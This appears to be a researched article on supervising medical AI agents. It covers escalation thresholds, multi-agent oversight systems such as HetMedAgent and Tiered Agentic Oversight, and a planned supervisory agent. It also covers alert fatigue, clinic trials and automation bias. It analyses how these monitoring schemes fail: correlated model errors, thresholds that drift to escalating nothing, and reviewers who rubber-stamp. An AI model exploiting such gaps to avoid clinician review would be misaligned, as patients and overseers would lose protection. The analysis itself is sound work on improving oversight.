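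### Disagreement between models

An agent can also give the same case to several models and send it to a clinician if they disagree. This can reveal uncertainty that a single model's score does not show. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in only one case in a thousand.

Models rarely make independent errors. If none of the three can open the hospital letter, all three will recommend renewing the woman's tablets, and their agreement is no evidence of what the letter contains. Models with similar training may share mistakes even when the record is complete. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Tiered Agentic Oversight* about such correlated errors in their own system, especially when its agents run on the same model.

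*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes HetMedAgent, a system that combines disagreement with two other signals. One specialist model reads reports of heart ultrasounds, another reads electrocardiograms, and a general language model combines their findings. It then predicts whether the patient will be admitted to hospital within 180 days, whether heart failure will be the cause, and how severe the episode will be.

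The system's uncertainty score is the average of three numbers. The first is 1 minus the confidence of the more confident specialist, where confidence is the geometric mean of token probabilities. The second measures how far the two specialists' findings differ in meaning. The third measures how much consecutive steps in the language model's reasoning differ. If the average exceeds a threshold, initially 0.5, the system sends the case to a clinician.

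Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence measure reflects certainty about tokens, not clinical correctness. It also uses only the more confident specialist, so a confident ultrasound reading can hide a very unsure electrocardiogram reading. The coherence measure can miss errors too, because a model that repeats the same mistake in similar words will look coherent.

Averaging can also, in practice, let one very confident specialist keep an ordinary case away from the clinician. Suppose one specialist is 95% confident, which contributes 0.05, and the disagreement is 0.28, about the average in the study. The reasoning score would have to exceed 1.17 to bring the average of the three scores above 0.5. It passes 1 only if consecutive steps point in opposite directions on the similarity measure, which is unlikely in any readable argument.

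Even so, the combined score separated harder cases from easier ones. Of 613 test cases from 514 patients, 114 (18.6%) exceeded the fixed threshold. The system's predictions were significantly better on the cases it kept than on those it escalated. Confidence alone separated them less well than all three numbers together.

### A threshold that learns from clinicians

HetMedAgent can also adjust its threshold, written θ, after each escalated case:

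**θ ← θ + 0.001(1 − 2m)**

Here m is 1 if the clinician changed the system's decision and 0 if she accepted it. The threshold rises by 0.001 after each acceptance, so the system escalates less, and falls by the same amount after each change, so it escalates more.

Wang and colleagues describe this as balancing efficiency and safety. They don't state where the balance lies, but it follows from the formula. If clinicians change a share s of the escalated cases, the average movement per case is

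(1 − s) × 0.001 − s × 0.001 = 0.001(1 − 2s).

The threshold stays steady on average only when s, the share of escalated cases that clinicians change, is one half. If clinicians change fewer than half, the threshold drifts upwards. The system then escalates only its most uncertain cases, and clinicians will probably change a larger share of those. The threshold therefore tends to settle where clinicians change about half of the escalated cases.

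The update gives a needless consultation and a needed one the same weight, although in medicine their consequences are seldom equal. Suppose clinicians change 10 of 100 escalated decisions and each change prevents a serious error. The formula would raise the threshold by 0.08, although a clinic would probably accept 90 short, needless reviews to stop 10 serious errors. With the invented prices used for the cost rule, a review was worth its cost even when the chance of error was only 1.5%.

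A clinic could change where the threshold settles by using unequal steps. For it to settle where clinicians change one escalation in 50, each change would have to lower the threshold 49 times as far as each acceptance raises it.

A reviewer who approves everything causes a worse problem. Her approvals raise the threshold by 0.1 over 100 escalations and count as evidence that the system needs less supervision, even if she never read the cases. The threshold may also get stuck, because only escalated cases produce feedback. If it rises above every case's uncertainty score, the system escalates nothing, and clinicians' feedback can no longer lower it. The cases that the system should have escalated but didn't are the best evidence that the threshold is too high, but they never enter the calculation. A clinic could fix this by having clinicians review a random sample of the cases that weren't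 escalated and including those results in the update.

The published test is consistent with the derivation but provides only limited evidence for it. Wang and colleagues put the 613 cases in random order, started the threshold at 0.5 and used the correct answers in place of a clinician's feedback. With the adaptive threshold, the system escalated 97 cases, 17 fewer than with the fixed threshold. It could escalate fewer cases only if the threshold had risen above 0.5, so acceptances must have outnumbered changes at some point in the run.

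The researchers measured success by dividing the system's accuracy score on the cases it kept by its score on those it escalated. This ratio rose from 1.468 to 1.679. A higher ratio means the escalated cases were harder for the system, but it doesn't measure how many hard cases the system kept. For example, a system that escalated a single case and got it wrong would have an infinite ratio even if it kept many other hard cases.

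Because the simulated clinician used correct answers, it also never missed an error or approved one out of habit. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the lack of weighting for clinical severity. They suggest adjusting the threshold for severity, limiting the size of each update and seeking agreement among several clinicians. Smaller updates would slow the threshold's drift, but it would still settle at one half. HetMedAgent is a decision-support system, so even when it doesn't escalate a case, it only makes recommendations to clinicians.

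### Risk gates and Tiered Agentic Oversight

A risk gate escalates any case where an error could do serious harm, however confident the agent is. It is a rough version of the cost rule, under which a lower chance of error is enough to justify review when the possible harm is greater. For example, a clinic might send every new blood thinner prescription to a doctor but let the agent renew skin cream prescriptions on its own.

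The gate depends on someone or something judging the risk correctly. In the system that Kim and colleagues built, Tiered Agentic Oversight, language models do this. They play roles such as nurse, physician and pharmacist, and they work in three tiers:

- Tier 1 has up to three agents, which screen for obvious risks and common problems.
- Tier 2 has up to two, which review the case in more depth within their specialties.
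- Tier 3 has one, which handles complex or critical cases.

One program chooses which kinds of expert the case needs, and another assigns them to tiers. Each agent then reports a risk level (low, medium, high or critical), its confidence in that assessment, its reasons and whether to escalate the case. A single vote to escalate starts the process, but the next tier can refuse the case and send it back. Tier 2 accepted 85% of the cases escalated to it, and Tier 3 accepted 70%. A final agent combines all the opinions, and the system may ask for a human.

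If no Tier 1 agent votes to escalate, the case never reaches the higher tiers. This may explain why removing the Tier 1 agents reduced safety the most in one of the paper's tests. Putting the strongest models in Tier 1 worked almost as well as using them in every tier. Many hospitals do the reverse, with the most experienced doctors seeing only the cases that others pass up to them.

Kim and colleagues found that the last agent's confidence was typically higher in cases where the system asked for human oversight than in other cases. Most cases with confidence above about 90% were high or critical risk. A trigger based only on low confidence would have missed many of the requests for oversight.

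The agents report confidence in their assessment of the *risk*, and an agent that is very confident a patient is in danger should ask for help. This is a simpler explanation of the result than the researchers' own, who call it counterintuitive and see it as a sign of sophisticated judgment. The result shows that reported confidence is a poor trigger for consulting a clinician unless the designer specifies what the agent should be confident about. It doesn't show that the agents' requests for help were justified.

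A small study with doctors tested the system on 20 triage scenarios. Each doctor first made a decision alone, then saw a flowchart of the agents' assessments and the final recommendation. The doctors rated whether human oversight was necessary, how confident they were that the system had dealt with the safety risks, and how appropriate its recommendation was. The paper mostly reports six doctors, though its discussion of their agreement also mentions five.

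The system got 8 of the 20 scenarios right by itself and 12 after it received the doctors' feedback, which didn't turn any right answers into wrong ones. The doctors averaged only 51.8% when they worked alone. Triage scenarios may not have one answer that most doctors accept. In the triage benchmark that the paper also uses, the right answer depends on which attribute the decision-maker is supposed to show, such as fairness or risk aversion.

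The doctors agreed moderately about which cases needed oversight, with a reliability score of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their ratings put the cases in a similar order, but that could happen even if they thought most of the escalations were unnecessary. A clinic therefore can't use the score to estimate how many escalations would be over-cautious.

### An AI that supervises other agents

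Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, proposes an agent that measures its uncertainty, checks whether its answer fits the context, monitors for ethical problems and hands control to a human when a check fails. The proposal is conceptual, and Roy leaves testing it to later work. The design also relies on the agent to detect its own mistakes.

The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health plans to give part of the job of choosing cases to a separate piece of software. Its ADVOCATE programme will fund agents for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. These agents are meant to adjust medicines, schedule appointments and recommend when a human should step in. A "supervisory agent" will check their recommendations.

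Stanford University will build the supervisor, according to TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program*. The planned system filters out unusual recommendations, then screens recommendations against rules, then uses a research agent to audit them. It should then explain its decisions. *ARPA-H Launches ADVOCATE to Transform Cardiovascular Care with Agentic AI*, by the consulting firm EverGlade, adds that the supervisor should work for any disease and provide oversight in real time without overburdening clinicians.

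The order makes sense if the early stages use few resources and leave less work for the research agent. An outlier filter could catch a dose ten times the normal one, and a rule could catch a drug that is dangerous for someone with high potassium. Neither would detect a normal dose of a drug that a hospital had stopped. The auditing agent might, but only if it can open records that the first agent couldn't. A supervisor with the same records and the same underlying model is likely to repeat many of the first agent's mistakes.

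Even a good supervisor would leave clinicians with many cases to read. As a made-up example, suppose agents make 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are unsafe, and the supervisor flags 90% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. Clinicians would then read 585 cases instead of 10,000, but 495 of those would be false alarms, so about 15% of the flags would be useful. The supervisor would also miss 10 unsafe recommendations. Its real error rates will depend on a system that Stanford has yet to build, as ADVOCATE has only just chosen its teams.

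### What the clinician needs to receive

A correct escalation can still fail if the clinician can't tell what the problem is. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a physician reports having prescribed the wrong medicines to a 21-year-old woman with kidney failure and a pacemaker, and asks for help writing an apology. The agents recognise the danger and escalate the case through all three tiers, but the request doesn't name the medicines. The feedback to the Tier 2 agent recommends including, in similar cases, the correct and incorrect drugs, the doses and the effects on the patient. A clinician who received only a warning of "critical" risk would have to start by asking what the woman took. The agent could have asked the physician that before escalating, or while waiting for a response.

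For the woman with the blood-pressure tablets, a useful hand-over might read:

> Do you approve a 90-day renewal of lisinopril 10 mg? The patient says she was in hospital three weeks ago, but the agent doesn't have access to the discharge letter. Her last kidney test on file was 14 months ago. She has four tablets left and has been told that a clinician will reply today.

The agent's message starts with the decision the clinician has to make, followed by the reason for the escalation, the relevant evidence with its date, and any missing evidence. If a hospital letter is missing, that may be the most important item, because the clinician then knows where to look. The number of tablets the patient has left determines how long the clinician can wait for the hospital to answer.

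The clinician should also be able to check the agent's reasoning. Atman Health plans to record the logic and evidence behind each recommendation, along with a hazard classification. That record would be useful in an investigation, but a clinician with three minutes can't read all of it. In the study of Tiered Agentic Oversight, doctors saw every agent's assessments in a flowchart, yet they did not consistently agree on how well the system had handled the safety risks. Kim and colleagues suggest that interpreting the interactions between so many agents was itself difficult. A short message with a link to the full record would probably be easier to use.

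Goodman and Morgan point out that researchers still don't know the best format for a hand-over, including whether clinicians do better with bullet points or a short summary, and with a long list of possible diagnoses or only the most likely few. Clinicians could miss a serious problem if they get too little information or too much, and too much could also lead to unnecessary tests. Goodman and Morgan call for controlled studies of how clinicians respond to different hand-overs, followed by larger trials that track doctors' decisions and patient outcomes.

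## What happens when clinicians are consulted too often?

Even a well-written hand-over takes a clinician's time, and most of the cases an alarm sends her will turn out to be harmless. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests, of which 20 (2%) are dangerous. The supervisory agent flags 90% of the dangerous requests (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 90% of the safe ones (its specificity). The clinician receives 116 alarms, and only 18 of them, about 16%, are for dangerous requests.

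Making the alarm more sensitive barely raises the share of alarms that are real. At 100% sensitivity, 20 of 118 are real, or 17%. Raising the specificity to 99% instead helps far more, because the clinician then gets about 28 alarms, of which 18 are real. The alarms become less useful as the agent becomes safer. If only 0.2% of requests are dangerous, fewer than 2 in 100 of the original alarm's warnings are real.

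With the invented prices used earlier, a review was worth its cost when the chance of error exceeded 1.5%. The alarms were right 16% of the time, so each of the 116 was still worth reviewing on its own. But a large number of alarms can change the figures in the cost rule. The catch rate falls if the clinician stops paying attention, and the cost of a review rises if other patients have to wait.

### How often clinicians override warnings

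Most of the evidence on attention comes from prescribing software. A doctor orders a drug, the software warns of an interaction or an allergy, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the warning. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs (2009) reports that physicians at a Rotterdam hospital, where she was managing the introduction of such software, told her they often overrode its warnings without reading them. This is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings because there are many and most are of little use.

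*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 publications and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety warnings, but only about a quarter of warnings of a serious overdose. In one hospital, the override rate for allergy warnings rose from roughly 50% to 75% over five years.

More recent figures are in the same range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors in one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction warnings. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of American primary-care practices, clinicians overrode 60% of 24,849 warnings, even though the practices had screened out many unimportant ones.

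Devices that monitor patients continuously have a similar problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. Frequent false alarms interrupted nurses and led some to ignore alarms, and a few wards switched alarms off.

### When overriding is the right decision

A high override rate doesn't prove that patients are being harmed. A doctor may know that her patient has taken the flagged drugs together for years, that no alternative exists, or that the allergy on file was only an upset stomach. Van der Sijs and colleagues call such overrides justified. They also point out that obeying a warning can cause a medication error, for example if a doctor cancels a drug the patient needs. That harm is part of *f* in the cost rule.

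In one reviewed study, experts agreed with 95.6% of clinicians' decisions to override valid warnings. In three studies, adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overridden warnings. Two of those studies also assessed whether the overrides had led to preventable adverse events, and 0.8% of overrides were judged to have done so in one study and none in the other.

Even a low rate of harm can lead to many adverse events when overrides are common. At the hospital where clinicians overrode 92% of interaction warnings, there were about 6,500 overrides. If 0.8% of those had led to preventable harm, there would have been about 52 adverse events. The 0.8% comes from a different setting, so this estimate only illustrates the scale.

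*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports less favourable results. Reviewers judged that 68% of 496 overrides were appropriate. Many of the rest exposed patients to serious risks, including toxic effects on the heart and sharp falls in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often, so the figure may not apply to other clinicians.

Clinicians may also override an alert because they aren't ready to act on it yet. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which clinicians overrode in 742 of 1,243 cases. In 650 of those, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. All three are reasonable, but clinicians chose these reasons from a list, which doesn't show that they followed through.

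Clinicians may be much more likely to accept a warning that tells them something new. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied software that warned doctors when they prescribed certain painkillers to patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Doctors accepted 63% of the 2,361 warnings, and the rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, so there is little sign that they tired of the warnings. They accepted 96% of warnings when the patient had not taken this kind of painkiller before, but only 40% when the patient had. Doctors may reasonably have treated past use as evidence that the patient tolerated the drug. But past use doesn't rule out future harm, and the acceptance rates can't show which warnings doctors were right to override.

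### Is the problem the number of warnings or the repetition?

Researchers have used "alert fatigue" to mean at least two things. One is overload, in which a clinician receives more information than she has time to sort. Another is desensitisation, in which she gradually stops responding to a warning because she has seen it so often. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

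One study covered three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Software had shown these clinicians nearly 1.3 million reminders, such as those for overdue vaccines, and about 326,000 drug warnings. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. A clinician's number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, which is evidence against desensitisation, though six is a small number to test.

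The 30% figure has a striking implication if it reflects cause and effect. Suppose a clinician would accept 40% of reminders if she received one per visit. Each extra reminder multiplies that share by 0.7, so the number she accepts in 100 visits would be:

- 40 with one reminder per visit
- 56 with two
- 59 with three
- 55 with four
- 48 with five.

Beyond three reminders, adding another would reduce the total number she acts on. The median clinician in the study received 3.2.

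However, Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, not the same clinician with more or fewer reminders. Clinicians with sicker patients get more reminders and may have good reasons to postpone some. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit a simple overload explanation. Van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between how often software gave warnings and how often doctors overrode them, although they had few studies to compare.

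The finding about repeats is easier to act on. If an agent hands over a patient every three months because of the same old allergy in her record, it is asking a clinician a question that a colleague has already answered. The agent should store the clinician's answer and ask again only if something relevant has changed.

Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed warnings that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Some felt less fatigue from useless warnings because they had stopped relying on them. If a clinic surveys its staff and finds little fatigue, that could therefore mean they no longer rely on the warnings.

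### Removing and grading warnings

One way to reduce excessive warnings is to switch off those that clinicians frequently override. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked physicians and pharmacists in one hospital which of these warnings could safely go, and concluded that switching them off for the whole hospital was problematic because physicians differed in what they knew about drugs and departments differed in how they monitored patients.

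Another remedy is to grade the warnings, so that only the most serious ones interrupt. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how a hospital's three levels worked:

| Level | Warnings | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The differences are very large, but they don't show that grading the warnings made doctors more attentive. The levels covered different kinds of error, so doctors may have responded to the content of a warning as well as its level. It is clearer that downgrading warnings about inappropriate conditions to reminders made those prescriptions more likely to go through. A clinic that moves a risk to the lowest level should expect clinicians to do almost nothing about it.

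Labeling warnings by seriousness may not help on its own. When van der Sijs added seriousness levels to the text of drug warnings, physicians were better informed but overrode more of the warnings. This might have been an improvement if they used the labels to dismiss trivial warnings faster, but we can't tell whether they did from a count of overrides.

Software can also learn which warnings a particular doctor ignores and stop showing them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent review, notes that this method has proved feasible only in single-site studies, as have graded warnings and requiring a reason for overriding serious warnings. If a doctor ignores good warnings, the software learns to stop showing those too, a weakness it shares with the self-adjusting threshold in HetMedAgent.

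### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, provides a larger test of graded interruption. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship, see most of its patients. Its AI Consult software uses a language model to check the patient's record during the visit. The software only advises, so it isn't an autonomous agent, but it has to make a similar choice about when to interrupt. It responds with one of three signals:

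- **Green** is a check mark that means the software has no concerns.
- **Yellow** is a bell for moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** is a pop-up for safety-critical concerns, which she must acknowledge before continuing. She can still keep her original decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the adjustments this simple design needed. Early versions gave too many red signals for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold but kept red for missing vital signs. In one version, acknowledging a red signal triggered another check of the unfinished note, which could produce another red signal. Penda also tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward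 about reversing it. The final version ran whenever the clinician finished a section of the record.

Even the green check mark had a purpose. Without it, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was on its way.

Penda then randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study compared nearly 40,000 visits, and physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the software rated a sample of 5,666. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided about one treatment error for every 14 visits.

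At first, clinicians who saw the software's red signals hardly responded to them. They left a red signal unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, as did the control group, where the software recorded the signals without showing them. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, appointed colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how her rate compared with others'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group. In the first month, before most of these changes, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been chance.

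Clinicians also seemed to learn from the signals. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but hardly changed in the control group. One consultation can make later ones unnecessary, a benefit the basic cost rule leaves out.

The colours predicted errors imperfectly. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment signal stayed red, 54% where it stayed yellow and 34% where it stayed green. For test ordering, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so red signals about tests interrupted clinicians without identifying riskier cases.

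The interruptions also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. If avoiding one treatment error takes 14 visits, the extra 3.4 minutes per visit add up to about 48 minutes of clinician time per error avoided. This figure is rough because it uses medians and because AI Consult also prevented errors in diagnosis and history-taking during the same time.

OpenAI, whose model runs AI Consult, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians who rated the visits agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group reported not feeling better, a difference that was not significant.

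In a later randomised trial funded by the Gates Foundation, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the software, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

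The trial also tested whether clinicians were right to disregard red signals. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of these signals and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, followed it partly in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 232 ignored signals, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice in the other 484, so counting only ignored signals would have missed most of the unjustified choices.

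This is nearly the opposite of the American findings on drug interactions, where reviewers thought most overrides were appropriate. The override rate alone wouldn't reveal the difference, so a clinic needs someone to read a sample of the cases.

Clinics should not aim for full compliance with the software's advice. Penda staff audited 100 cases from an early version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. However, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, reports that physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. At that rate, the chance of finding none in the earlier audit would have been less than one in a thousand. The two teams probably used different standards, or the cases differed. Either way, clinicians had good reason to keep checking the software's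 advice.

### An escalation can't be clicked away

An alert interrupts a clinician during her own work, when she has already met the patient and made a plan. If she dismisses the alert, her plan goes ahead. An escalation requires her to make the whole decision about someone she may never have met. She has no existing plan, so she needs longer to understand the case, and nothing happens until she decides.

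The override rates above therefore can't predict how clinicians will treat escalations. A tired doctor who dismisses an alert is trusting her own judgment. But when an escalation includes the agent's recommendation, the easiest response is to approve it, which means trusting the software. Separate research covers this kind of lax checking. The findings on repetition, timing and relevance probably do apply to escalations, since they concern whether a message is worth reading, but none of these studies tested them on escalations.

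A clinician can dismiss a hundred alerts in a few minutes, whereas a hundred escalations form a queue.

### How waiting times grow

Suppose a clinician needs three minutes on average to decide an escalation, so she can handle at most 20 an hour. Escalations arrive at random, and some take longer than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average wait before she opens a case is

**wait = review time × u / (1 − u)**

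where *u* is the share of her time that reviews take up.

| Escalations per hour | Share of her time used | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 19.8 | 99% | about 5 hours |

Escalations start to queue well before the clinician is fully busy, because several sometimes arrive together and she can't save up idle minutes for those times. Going from 18 to 19 escalations an hour adds only three minutes of work but doubles the wait. At 20 or more, the queue keeps growing. An agent that escalated 28% of its requests, as Utah's did in its first five months, would reach that limit at about 71 requests an hour.

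These figures are long-run averages. A clinic might see the longest waits if it carries a backlog into the next day, but not if it clears its queue every evening.

The extra escalation also delays everyone behind it. In this model, about 8 patients are waiting on average when there are 18 escalations an hour, and about 18 are waiting when there are 19. Each additional escalation therefore adds around ten hours of waiting, spread over many patients. The cost rule set *k* at 10 dollars, including 2 dollars for one patient's wait, but for a nearly full queue, *k* should include all ten hours. An over-cautious escalation can therefore be expensive even if the clinician settles it in a minute.

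How much the delay matters depends on the patient. The woman with four blood-pressure tablets left loses nothing if she waits an hour. If the answer comes on Friday evening, after her pharmacy has closed for the weekend, she may start to run short. If it takes a week, she will miss doses. A delay could lead to a seizure in someone about to run out of epilepsy medicine. Even an hour might be far too long for a patient who tells an agent about chest pain.

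Retrospective review has queues too, although patients don't notice them. If the agent renews a drug that a hospital had stopped, the patient may keep taking it while the renewal waits for review.

The same formula suggests several ways to shorten the wait without adding clinicians:

- **Write better hand-overs.** If a clearer message cuts the average review from three minutes to two, the wait at 18 escalations an hour falls from 27 minutes to 3.
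- **Share one queue.** Two clinicians who each receive 18 escalations an hour have average waits of 27 minutes. If they take cases from a shared queue instead, the average falls to about 13 minutes, because neither is idle while the other has a backlog.
- **Put urgent cases first.** If a tenth of the escalations are urgent and the clinician always takes those next, they wait about 3 minutes on average and the others about 30. But this depends on the agent recognising which cases are urgent, and a patient whose emergency looks routine will wait slightly longer than before.

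The clinic can also send fewer cases. As with alerts, though, removing escalations helps only if they are the right ones to remove.

### One anaesthesiologist, several operating rooms

Anaesthesia is an established example of one clinician supervising several cases at once. In many American hospitals, an anaesthesiologist oversees nurse anaesthetists or trainees in two to four operating rooms. The nurses or trainees look after the patients most of the time, but the anaesthesiologist should be in the room for critical parts of each case, such as putting the patient to sleep.

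A clinician covering several rooms can have a manageable average workload and still be needed in two rooms at once. If each of three rooms needs her 20% of the time, at random, she is busy for no more than 60% of the day. Yet two or more rooms need her simultaneously about 10% of the time, compared with 4% if she covers only two rooms.

In practice, many operating rooms begin their first case at the same time, so they don't need the anaesthesiologist at random times. If three rooms start together, all three patients need her at once and two have to wait. A hospital can reduce these waits by staggering start times or adding anaesthesiologists early in the day.

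A gap in supervision doesn't necessarily harm patients, however. Finding out whether thinner supervision does requires comparing patient outcomes, and even a small difference would matter. In a hypothetical example, if major complications rose from 5% to 5.5% of patients when each anaesthesiologist covered more rooms, one more patient in every 200 would have a major complication.

Such a comparison can mislead if hospitals don't assign staffing at random. A busy hospital might have both thin staffing and worse aftercare. Managers might also give easier cases to the anaesthesiologists who cover the most rooms, which would make the true effect larger than it appears.

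One clinician can safely oversee far more renewals than operations, because most renewals can wait for hours while anaesthesia can become an emergency within minutes. A clinic therefore can't simply copy a ratio such as one to three from the operating room, but it can prepare for several cases needing a clinician at once, as happens there. It should record when escalations arrive and count how often more of them need an urgent answer than the clinicians on duty can give. A weekly average would hide a rush on Monday morning. The clinic can also hold routine renewals until the afternoon, much as a hospital can stagger its operations.

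Supervising medical agents may be riskier in one respect than supervising anaesthesia staff. A patient at home whose agent has escalated her case may have nobody with her until the clinician answers, whereas a patient whose anaesthesiologist is delayed in another room still has a trained person at her side who can act.

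## How well do clinicians check a system that is usually right?

An agent that is right 98% of the time gives a clinician 49 sound renewals for every bad one. If she reads them all carefully, she will nearly always agree with the agent, and the effort will seem wasted. Clinicians stop checking because most of the agent's work is good, unlike in alert fatigue, where people stop reading warnings because most of them are useless.

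### Complacency and bias

In a 2010 review of research on pilots and other operators, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguish two problems. Automation complacency means checking a system's work less often or less closely because it has been reliable. Automation bias is a failure of judgment, in which someone follows the system's wrong advice or misses a problem it didn't flag.

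Suppose the woman whose hospital stopped her blood-pressure tablets did have the hospital's letter in her record. A complacent clinician approves the renewal without opening the letter. A clinician with automation bias might read that the hospital stopped the tablets and still approve the renewal, because she assumes the agent took the letter into account. The woman gets the wrong tablets either way, but the remedies differ. Making the first clinician open the letter would help, while the second needs a reason to trust her own reading over the agent's. Parasuraman and Manzey think complacency and automation bias overlap, since both depend on where people direct their attention, and that both affect experts as well as beginners.

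### Why checking gets worse

One cause of missed errors is divided attention. In the laboratory experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, people missed many of an automated system's failures when they had to watch it while doing other tasks by hand. They monitored it well when that was their only job. A clinician who approves renewals between patients is also dividing their attention.

Another cause is learned trust. At 30 renewals a day, an agent that is right 98% of the time makes an error roughly every other day. At 99.8%, it makes one about every 17 working days. A clinician who skips her checks on a busy afternoon will almost always see no consequences, and if she does let an error through, she may never hear about it, so the agent seems more reliable to her than it is. Checking less can be a reasonable response to a reliable system, but it saves the clinician time by exposing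 the patient to more risk.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2013 study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

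Most of the experiments below contain far more errors or cancers than real work does, which can make reviewers look more alert than they would be in a clinic. For example, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used one examination with cancer for every healthy one in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. By contrast, in the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists working without AI found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women.

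Improving the agent can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch, but the improvement would usually still be worth having. If an agent makes 20 errors and the clinician catches 80%, four get through. If a better agent makes two, at most two get through, even if the clinician has stopped checking.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

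| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings and more inclined to follow a suggestion that was too high, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

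These figures compare images that had correct suggestions with images that had incorrect ones, rather than readings with and without AI. Part of the gap is probably because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, and the twelve images with incorrect suggestions may have been harder to read. Sánchez adds that the AI's 30% error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. With a lower error rate, radiologists would see less bad advice but would also have less reason to suspect it, so the result could change in either direction.

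*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller study in another part of radiology, found a sharper difference between novices and experts. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI, which had wrongly marked some of the scans as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called the wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each group produced only 30 such readings, so the experts' resistance needs confirming. It may also be easier to dismiss a mark on a particular blood vessel, which the reader can inspect, than a rating for a whole breast image. Sánchez suggests that AI advice helps most when it is easy to check, but no trial in his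 review tested this.

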